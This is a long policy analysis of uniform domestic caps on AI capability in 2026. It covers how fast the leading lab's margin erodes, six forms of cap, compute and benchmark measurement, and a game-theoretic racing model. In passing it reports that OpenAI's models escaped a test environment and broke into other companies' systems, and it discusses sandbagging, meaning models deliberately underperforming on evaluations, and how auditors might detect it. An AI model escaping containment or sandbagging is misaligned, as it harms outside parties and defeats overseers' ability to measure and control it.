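# Uniform domestic caps on AI capability and the erosion of the leading lab's advantage

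## Leads, caps and the idea of spending a lead on safety

A uniform domestic cap on AI capability is a government rule that limits how far or how fast laboratories may develop artificial intelligence, with the same terms for every laboratory in the country. It is part of a wider plan for the arrival of very capable AI, in which the leading developer slows down while it is still ahead and uses the time to make its systems safer. A developer with close competitors cannot slow down much on its own, because they would soon pass it, but a government could slow all of them at once.

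The main objection to such a cap is that the leading lab's head start may run out before anyone uses it for safety. The cap stops the leading lab first, while the labs behind it keep catching up. Domestic labs can do so until they reach the cap themselves, and foreign labs face no cap.

### What a lead is, and what spending one means

A capability lead is how far one developer's best AI system outperforms another's. Developers and analysts usually give it in months because capability has no natural unit. Ten extra points on a test have no fixed value in general, and scores on different tests can't be added together. If a follower's newest system performs about as well as one the leader had three months ago, the leader is three months ahead and can consider how many of those months it could give up.

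Dating systems in this way requires a common scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, scores 161.3 on that index. Claude Fable 5, which its competitor Anthropic released on 9 June, scores 161.0. On this evidence, OpenAI led Anthropic by about 47 days.

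To spend (or "burn") a lead is to slow capability work while still ahead and use the time for safety work. Safety work includes testing, protection against theft, and research on alignment, meaning methods for making a system pursue the aims its developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such time had only recently become worth having. In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries safety researchers, and he likened studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thought that by 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

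Anthropic has also described giving up time on two occasions. In October 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. The following month, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and that a thief could copy.

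Outsiders can confirm little of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The delay and the acceleration could both be real, since a company can postpone one training run and still move faster overall, but a lab has spent a lead only if its capability work slowed.

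### The domestic margin and the national margin

How much time a lab can give up depends on which competitor would overtake it first. Suppose lab A leads the world, with lab B, in the same country, two months behind and lab C, abroad, eight months behind. The domestic margin is the leading lab's lead over the next lab in its own country, which is two months in this example. The national margin is the lead of the country's best lab over the best foreign lab, which is eight months.

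If A stops work on capabilities, B catches up after two months. If A slows down instead, it stays ahead for longer but gains no extra time for safety. At half speed, A loses half a month of its lead every month, so B catches up after four months, during which A gives up two months of capability work. In general, a lab with a lead of L months that works at a fraction s of its full speed stays ahead for L/(1 − s) months and gives up L months of capability work in that time, whatever the value of s.

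A rule that stops both A and B keeps B from overtaking A. The next lab that can reach A's level is C, which needs eight months. The main attraction of a uniform cap is that it gives the country those eight months to spend on safety, whereas A acting alone had two.

The example overstates the time a cap could use by treating all eight months as available, although few governments would plan to finish in a tie. It also understates that time by assuming C advances at the same speed whatever A and B do. In practice followers learn from leaders, so C would slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs halted. Even a year is at the bottom of the range Amodei hoped for.

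### How short the domestic margin is

Epoch AI's index gives a rough history of which models have led. GPT-4 led for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. According to Epoch's figures, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

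That count covers models, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the one it replaces. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro took first place from its GPT-5.4 Pro. The time a rival company needed to catch up is a more useful measure of the domestic margin. Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate of that time, if a rival is counted as having caught up once it comes within half a point of the leading model.

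| Model in front (release, score) | First rival company to draw level (release, score) | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenAI (7 Aug 2025, 150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, Google (18 Nov 2025, 153.4) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI (7 Oct 2025, 150.5) | Gemini 3 Pro, Google (18 Nov 2025, 153.4) | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google (18 Nov 2025, 153.4) | GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI (11 Dec 2025, 154.7) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI (11 Dec 2025, 154.7) | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (5 Feb 2026, 155.6) | 56 |
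| GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI (5 Feb 2026, 155.9) | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (5 Feb 2026, 155.6) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI (5 Mar 2026, 157.9) | Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (28 May 2026, 158.3) | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI (23 Apr 2026, 161.3) | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (9 June 2026, 161.0) | 47 |

The median gap is 47 days, again about seven weeks, and the longest is under three and a half months. Similarly, Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies, those with the most capable models, are "rarely more than a few months apart", and he called a six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason, as Lotz reported.

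These figures are imprecise. Epoch's uncertainty range is 158.2 to 169.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 158.4 to 170.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so the index cannot show which is better. The news site ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but in Epoch's table GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead. Epoch says that scores can shift as new results come in, even for models whose own data have not changed, and that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests. Release dates also miss any lead a company holds with an unreleased model, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos for several months. The true domestic lead may at times have been longer than the public record suggests, though hardly as long as a year.

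A margin this short affects what a company will do on its own. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days across the industry, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Anthropic's wait is shorter than a seven-week margin, but even a 60-day wait is longer. A lab could still do research with its older models during the wait, so it would lose less ground than one that had stopped research.

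### The objection to a cap

A uniform cap may let followers gain on the leader, whether the government sets a maximum level of capability, limits the rate of progress or restricts the computing power used for research. If the rule forbids anything more capable than A's present system, for example, lab B reaches A's level after two months and stops there. A has then lost its domestic lead, whether or not it did any safety work in those months, and B didn't have to do any to catch up. If the government later lifts the rule, A can no longer slow down by itself without falling behind B.

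Lab C is not subject to the cap, so after five months it is three months behind instead of eight. Part of that loss is intended, since a country that spends its lead on safety expects the lead to shrink. The loss is a serious objection to the cap if no safety work gets done in those months, or if the cap lasts so long that C takes over the frontier and the country's rules no longer cover the most dangerous systems.

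Amodei accepts that the national lead limits how much a country can slow down. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough. None had a clear answer, and she concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". This is a serious practical difficulty for a cap, because a government that never thinks its lead is large enough won't agree to give up any of it.

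Others doubt that the lead would disappear so fast. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues against what it calls a common intuition, that China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead. Its reason is that Chinese labs depend heavily on following American ones.

### How the question became practical in 2026

For several years, the people who argued for slowing AI were mainly critics of the industry. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international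 effort to build those tools. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The signatories turned to government because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Experts who spoke to Nolan concluded that the labs want a neutral authority to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, which points towards a uniform cap.

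People who use the word "pacing" may want different things. AI Futures Project uses it to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a given jurisdiction. The think tank IFP calls the term vague and proposes something narrower. Under its proposal, a government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that carry severe risks. Once a company crossed a set threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing capabilities. IFP adds that policy should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, which is similar to the concern that a cap would erode the leader's advantage.

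Amodei's essay followed in September. He wrote that he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic with more capable systems. He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Governments would then seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. He held that companies could coordinate their pacing without losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed that pacing was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

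President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which also describes a hostile reaction from China. The White House later backed a voluntary accord on company safeguards, but such an accord cannot force a reluctant competitor to keep the same pace.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. On the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Business Times judged that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. At the start of December, these limits were still requests to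 Congress. The federal government had interfered with particular releases, and export controls had kept two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks earlier in the year, but the government had set no common limit on how capable American labs' systems may be or how quickly labs may build them.

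## What a uniform cap makes equal and what it leaves unequal

The same cap can affect labs very differently. A maximum level of capability lets followers catch up with the leader, whereas a rule that halves every lab's speed slows them all from the first day. Whether a cap uses up the leader's margin over its domestic rivals depends on what the cap makes equal, and the proposals differ a good deal on this.

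### Six forms of cap

A ceiling forbids any system above a fixed level of capability. Once every lab has reached it, their best systems are equally capable, though the labs may still differ in most other ways. A rate limit restricts how fast each lab may advance. It makes their speeds equal but does not change the gap between them.

A cap on training compute limits how much calculation goes into training one model. Labs that use the same amount can still produce different models if one has better methods. A compute floor sets the shares of a lab's computing power that go to customers and to safety research, which limits the share left for capability research. These shares are the same for every lab, so a lab with twice as many chips still has twice as many for capability research.

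An R&D-model lag lets labs use only models that are at least a certain age in their own AI research. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a lab restricted to older models makes slower progress. Every lab then works with models of the same age, but the leader's are still better. If the leader has been two months ahead all along, its nine-month-old model is two months ahead of its competitor's nine-month-old model.

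A risk ceiling slows a lab just enough to keep its estimated risk of catastrophe per month below a set figure. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a formula for that risk:

risk per month = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

If the government sets a limit of c per month, the highest speed at which a lab may advance is v = (c·e^S − h)/k, where h is the danger of running a system as capable as the lab's present one, k is the danger of each unit of advance, and S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the formula to a single lab, but it can also be used to compare several labs under a common limit. Danger rises with capability in this model, so if two labs have the same safety knowledge, the more capable one has to advance more slowly. With enough extra safety knowledge, it could advance faster than the other. None of the other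 five caps lets a lab advance faster by doing safety work.

The table below includes what Gan says a regulator would have to observe to enforce a risk ceiling, a compute floor or an R&D-model lag.

| Cap | What it makes equal | What it leaves unequal | What a regulator has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Highest permitted capability | Chips, methods, staff, safety knowledge | Capability of each lab's best model, released or not |
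| Rate limit | Speed of advance | Distance between labs | Changes in capability over time |
| Training-compute cap | Computation per model | Efficiency of methods, number of experiments | Size of each training run |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated risk per month | Speed | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |
| Compute floor | Shares of computing power | Total computing power | How labs classify their computing; published safety research |
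| R&D-model lag | Minimum age of research tools | Quality of those tools | Which models do capability research |

### Three labs under a ceiling and a rate limit

Suppose labs A, B and C are all in one country, with B two months behind A and C five months behind. They advance at the same constant speed and learn nothing from each other. The government caps capability at A's current level for 12 months. B reaches the cap at month 2 and C at month 5, so all three resume from the same level when the cap lifts. A has lost 12 months of progress, B 10 and C 7.

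If the government instead holds every lab to half speed for the year, each makes six months' worth of progress and the capability gaps stay the same. The time lags double, to four and ten months, because A now takes four months to make the progress it used to make in two. Once the labs return to full speed, the lags shrink back to two and five months.

A ceiling can also rise over time. If it starts at A's present level and rises at half A's normal speed, A advances as it would under the half-speed rule. But B and C can go at full speed until they reach the ceiling, B at month 4 and C at month 10, so A loses the lead it would have kept under the half-speed rule. A government could also freeze every lab where it stands, which is a rate limit of zero.

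| Rule in force for 12 months | A's progress (months at full speed) | B draws level | C draws level | Lags of B and C once back at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at A's present level | 0 | Month 2 | Month 5 | None |
| Ceiling that rises at half speed | 6 | Month 4 | Month 10 | None |
| Every lab at half speed | 6 | Never | Never | 2 and 5 months |
| Every lab frozen | 0 | Never | Never | 2 and 5 months |

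How much of the lead survives also depends on how long the ceiling lasts. After three months, B would be level with A, but C would still be two months behind. Suppose a ceiling sits h months of progress above the leader and lasts D months, with D longer than h. A follower that began g months behind is then g − (D − h) months behind when the ceiling lifts, or level if this is zero or less. With a domestic margin of about seven weeks, a ceiling at the leader's present level preserves some of the lead only if it lasts less time than that.

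Existing schemes include both types. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online proposal, would put all frontier companies on one schedule of training, evaluation and approval. If the permitted level rises in steps on such a schedule, followers can use each wait to catch up with the leader and start the next round level with it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier scheme, works more like a freeze. When one developer's model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, the other developers also pause related research. If they all stop where they are, the gaps between them remain.

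### The AI Futures Project's four instruments

AI Futures Project proposes introducing four instruments, roughly in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power running existing models for outside customers. Neither the leader nor its followers would then have computing power left for training, but a company outside the rule could keep catching up. The group regards the pause as a stopgap. It expects companies to prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

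The next instrument sets a minimum share of each company's computing power for serving outside customers and another for safety research. In the group's example, these shares are 70% and 25%, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the figures. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise they could get research done through their customers.

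AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. It would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that labeled capability research as safety work would then pay for the research itself and share the benefit with all its competitors. Too much openness, however, may lead companies to keep their best methods out of experiments they have to publish. The group would start with a floor of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement was producing more safety progress than capability progress.

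As an alternative to compute floors, the group suggests an R&D-model lag of perhaps nine months, which would restrict the age of the models used for AI research. Auditors would examine what a model was doing to decide whether it counted as AI research. The wording does not restrict who made the model, so a follower might be able to use the leader's older public models and work with equally good tools. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment, and that it would be hard to say when training ends. Companies that update their models continually might each choose the date that suited them.

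The last instrument is a risk ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk for the coming period, and the government would combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best regime if it worked well, because companies would slow down only where doing so reduced risk. It also thinks this is the easiest regime for a government to abuse, and it expects companies to press assessors for favourable estimates.

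All four instruments need auditors whom a company cannot send away. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that the only demonstrated example of employee-level access, by the evaluation organisation METR at Anthropic, is voluntary. A company could grant access while the findings were harmless and withdraw it when they threatened a training run.

AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China but not any company's lead over its domestic competitors. It says a slowdown based on compute would apply "to all frontier companies equally", meaning that a government could not use the rule to punish a company it disliked. Such a rule would still leave companies with very different resources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of about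 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 615,000. If the rule let each company use 5% of its computing power for capability research, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 87,000 chips and SpaceXAI about 31,000, so OpenAI would keep its advantage of nearly three to one.

Publishing safety research would narrow the gaps instead, because followers could read the leader's findings, including any that helped with capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. The labs then share one frontier and none can get ahead. A safety floor would move the labs only slightly toward that outcome.

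A compute floor also slows labs by a smaller proportion than it cuts their research computing. In Gan's model, labs at full speed spend half their computing power on capability research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. With a quarter of their computing power on research, they take 22.1 months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so cutting research computing to a quarter of its usual level only halves the speed. Total computing power also doubles every six months, so a lab that slows down has more of it when it reaches each later stage. These are assumptions, not measurements, but they suggest that a government that wants to halve research speed would have to cut research computing by much more than half.

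### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators can measure computing power more easily than capability, and can do so before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that training compute is a good indicator of a model's capabilities and risks. It also reported that the amount developers used was doubling about every six months.

A lab whose methods are twice as efficient keeps its advantage under an equal cap on computing power. Without the cap, a competitor could match it by waiting six months for its computing power to double at the usual rate of growth. With the cap, the competitor has to improve its methods instead. An advantage in efficiency can therefore last as long as the cap does, whereas a lead in time disappears within a few months.

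The size of such advantages is partly known. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used regression on scores from one broad test to separate the effects of training compute, field-wide progress, company-specific methods and the peculiarities of individual models. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, which seems to imply that an equal cap would bring the leading labs nearly level.

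Compute mattered so much partly because it varied so much. The best model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much as the best one at the start. If a cap removed that variation, differences in method would matter more, and some of them are large. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. They found weak evidence that companies with smaller models do better on this measure, so Microsoft would not necessarily lead under a cap near the frontier. Even after they adjusted for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Under equal compute, the lead could therefore depend on which lab happened to train an unusually good model.

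Better methods also let labs do more with a fixed amount of compute. In the same data, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50. A fixed compute cap would therefore allow increasingly capable systems, unlike a ceiling on capability.

The link between training compute and capability has probably weakened since then. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from each model's size and the amount of its training data, and their sample ends in early 2025. Much progress now comes after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. A cap on pretraining compute would restrict neither. A cap on the whole training run would still not cover experiments. According to Epoch AI, experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024,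 and the pattern was similar at other labs. A lab with more chips could keep every run under the cap and try more ideas. The government could limit total research compute instead, but auditors would then have to classify everything a lab does.

### Measuring capability directly

A ceiling or a rate limit avoids these problems only if someone can measure capability precisely enough to distinguish labs that are weeks apart. AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests that developers cannot prepare for. That index is currently too imprecise, since the ranges for the leading models overlap. The 11-point range for Claude Fable 5 is equivalent to more than eight months of progress, since the leading score rose by about as much between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Comparisons between two models may be somewhat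 more precise than this implies, because models that take the same tests may share some of the error.

A rate limit is even harder to enforce, because the regulator has to measure a change. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Anthropic's own tests show capabilities improving faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration by August 2026. If experts disagree about whether frontier capabilities are improving faster, a regulator would struggle to prove that one company had exceeded its limit over a few months.

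Developers also cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a cautious lab would stop well short of the cap. A lab willing to train closer to it might end up with the best permitted model. Labs could also make their models underperform on purpose during tests, which is called sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI auditors to search a company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

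### Who leads when a ceiling lifts

In the three-lab example, everyone restarts level. Real labs would soon separate again because a ceiling leaves them with different resources.

Chips are the easiest of these to count. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so OpenAI had 46% more. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, OpenAI would be about 21% faster with equally good methods. If the two labs started level, OpenAI would be about two months ahead after a year, which is longer than the present domestic margin. The estimates are rough and their ranges overlap. Anthropic also had about as capable a model as OpenAI in June 2026, so it must have made up for any shortage of chips in other ways. Labs can also rent more capacity, as Anthropic and Google now do from SpaceX.

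These differences limit what economic models of identical labs can show. In Gan's model, a common limit on the share each lab devotes to research leaves every lab's chance of commercial leadership unchanged, because all the labs arrive together. Labs with unequal chips would arrive at different times even if they devoted the same share to research.

Unused algorithms could matter more than chips. Unless a cap also stops research, labs will develop methods that they can't apply to their largest models until it lifts. In the example, A has twelve months at the cap for this work, B has ten and C has seven. If each month yields half a month of progress once the cap lifts, A will then lead B by one month and C by two and a half, which is half of its original lead over each.

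That calculation assumes that A spends the wait preparing for the restart. If A instead does safety work for all twelve months, as the plan intends, while B works on new methods for ten, B comes out five months ahead. A ceiling alone therefore gives the leader a reason not to spend the time on safety. A lab that does spend it on safety takes a commercial risk, even though the law has stopped its competitors from passing it for a year. Adding a compute floor would reduce that risk by requiring every lab to put the same share of its computing power into safety research.

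Safety knowledge helps a lab lead only if the rule that replaces the cap favors safer systems. Under a risk ceiling, a lab that had used its time under the cap to make its systems safer could advance faster than its competitors. If all limits ended, the same knowledge would give it no extra speed, and its competitors would also have any results it had published.

The six caps do not restrict staff. AI Futures Project lists human researchers among the things a government could regulate but proposes no rule for them, while IFP's plan to shift resources away from the riskiest research covers people as well as computing power. During a long cap, researchers can change employers and take what they know about unused methods with them, which could help followers whose methods were behind.

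Growth in computing power can also shorten the time a lead lasts after the restart. If computing power doubles every six months, labs have four times as much after a year and, on Gan's assumption, do research twice as fast. A gap that would have taken two months to close then takes one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) makes a similar point about two countries. When both pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower could close it sooner. A domestic freeze or rate limit may therefore preserve the leader's capability advantage while growth in computing power reduces the time the leader could later spend on safety.

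## Whether the leading lab's own margin is worth protecting

A cap on capability removes the leading lab's domestic margin, but that matters for safety only if the lab would have used the margin well. The case for protecting the margin rests on four premises, all of which must be true: the leader is more careful than its followers, it would spend its margin on safety, a cap would take the margin away, and nothing else would provide the same safety benefit.

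### Whether the leader is the careful one

A rule that preserves the leader's margin helps whichever lab is in front. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each led Epoch AI's index since the start of 2024. They could each have been the most careful lab while they led only if the most careful lab changed whenever the leader did.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a theoretical reason to expect a leading lab to be more careful. It models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, the more capable teams take more precautions, because they can give up some speed and still expect to win. A leader in this model is careful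 because it is ahead, so if B overtook A, B would become the more careful of the two. The model therefore supports keeping some gap between labs, but it gives no reason to prefer A's lead to B's.

Anyone who wants to protect a particular lab's lead needs evidence about that lab. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for caution, but critics dispute it. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item. OpenAI was slightly ahead of Anthropic on Epoch's index in June. In July it disclosed that its agents had broken into a second company, Modal Labs, in addition to Hugging Face, according to Axios. One accident isn't enough to rank the labs by caution, but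 it is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the leading lab is the safest.

### What the labs did with their leads in 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

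In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. It would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead. Anthropic explained in the policy that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

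This revision makes the domestic margin more important. Anthropic's old commitment applied whether the company was ahead or behind. The new one applies only if it is ahead, so a cap that let OpenAI and Google catch up would remove its stated reason to pause. But the median domestic margin is about seven weeks, and Anthropic decides for itself whether a lead of that size is significant. It can also change the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions issued by 8 July, the last of which still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

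Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change and defends it. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them made it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. In a follow-up post, *Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz takes up Peter Wildeford's suggested test of whether Anthropic keeps to the rules it now publishes for the whole industry, at least while it is in front. By that test, if it doesn't, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

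The pauses later in the year are better evidence than the policy, because the labs lost time by pausing. The largest was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, which is most of a typical domestic margin. If the delay was as Amodei described it, at least one lab will give up a large part of a lead for alignment and security work. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, and Sam Altman said the incident had forced it to, according to Axios. That pause came after the harm, and a lab with no lead might have had to do the same.

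At the end of November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause costs a company sales, but it reduces a lead in capability only a little, because the company's researchers can keep improving unreleased models.

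So labs that are ahead will sometimes pause for weeks, usually after a warning, and they choose the length themselves. These pauses are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for, and a domestic margin of seven weeks could not provide that much time even if the leader used all of it.

### What a common rule could put in its place

A ceiling on capability eliminates the leading lab's margin if it lasts long enough for the follower to reach it, but a freeze or a rate limit does not. The third premise therefore holds only for some caps.

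Losing its lead under a cap may not matter to the leading lab, because it can do its safety work without a lead if the law also holds back its competitors. It could run a long evaluation and still have a model as capable as any its domestic competitors were allowed to build.

This reply holds only while the rule is in force. The leader may also hesitate to spend its time under the cap on safety if it expects competitors to be preparing for the restart. Still, a common rule could bring much more delay than a leader could by acting alone, and economists have tried to estimate the difference.

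### Gan's three racing labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three identical labs during a "takeoff period", the stretch from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, chooses one fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three.

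The labs also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning it, so a lab that arrives a year before two level rivals has a 55% chance instead of one in three. A lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ r + (N − 1)·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where V is the cumulative hazard that the extra month removes, r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, κ is the strength of the advantage from arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first r is ordinary impatience. The next term appears because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The last is the pull of the prize. With Gan's numbers, the three terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, so a racing lab slows down only if a month of delay removes at least 8.3% of cumulative hazard (the terms are rounded).

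A common rule changes this calculation because all the labs slow together. None improves its chance of winning the prize by speeding up, and the industry takes the whole danger into account. Only the 0.25% remains. The table gives the results, using the common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff.

| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
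|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model adds an estimate of the difference between racing and coordination. That difference is smaller if racing is less dangerous. With a 25% chance of catastrophe under racing, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. If the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the labs choose to spend half their computing power on research.

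A delay of 51 months is also far longer than any estimate of the American lead over China, and Gan's model has no foreign labs. The version of the rule that limits the delay to 12 months is more realistic, since that roughly matches AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. This version lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, about 40% of the reduction under the unlimited rule.

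Gan also calculates the effect of restraint by one lab alone. If that lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they would finish the takeoff in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as that from a common rule at the same pace. Milder restraint by one lab, to 5% or 10% of its computing power, also achieves a similarly small share of the reduction from a common rule.

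This comparison understates what a leader might do, because the lab that slows down in Gan's model starts level with its rivals and so has no lead to give up. Gan lists observable leads among the features that could change the results. The model therefore supports a common rule over restraint by one of several equally advanced labs, but it can't be used to estimate the value of the lead that a ceiling would remove.

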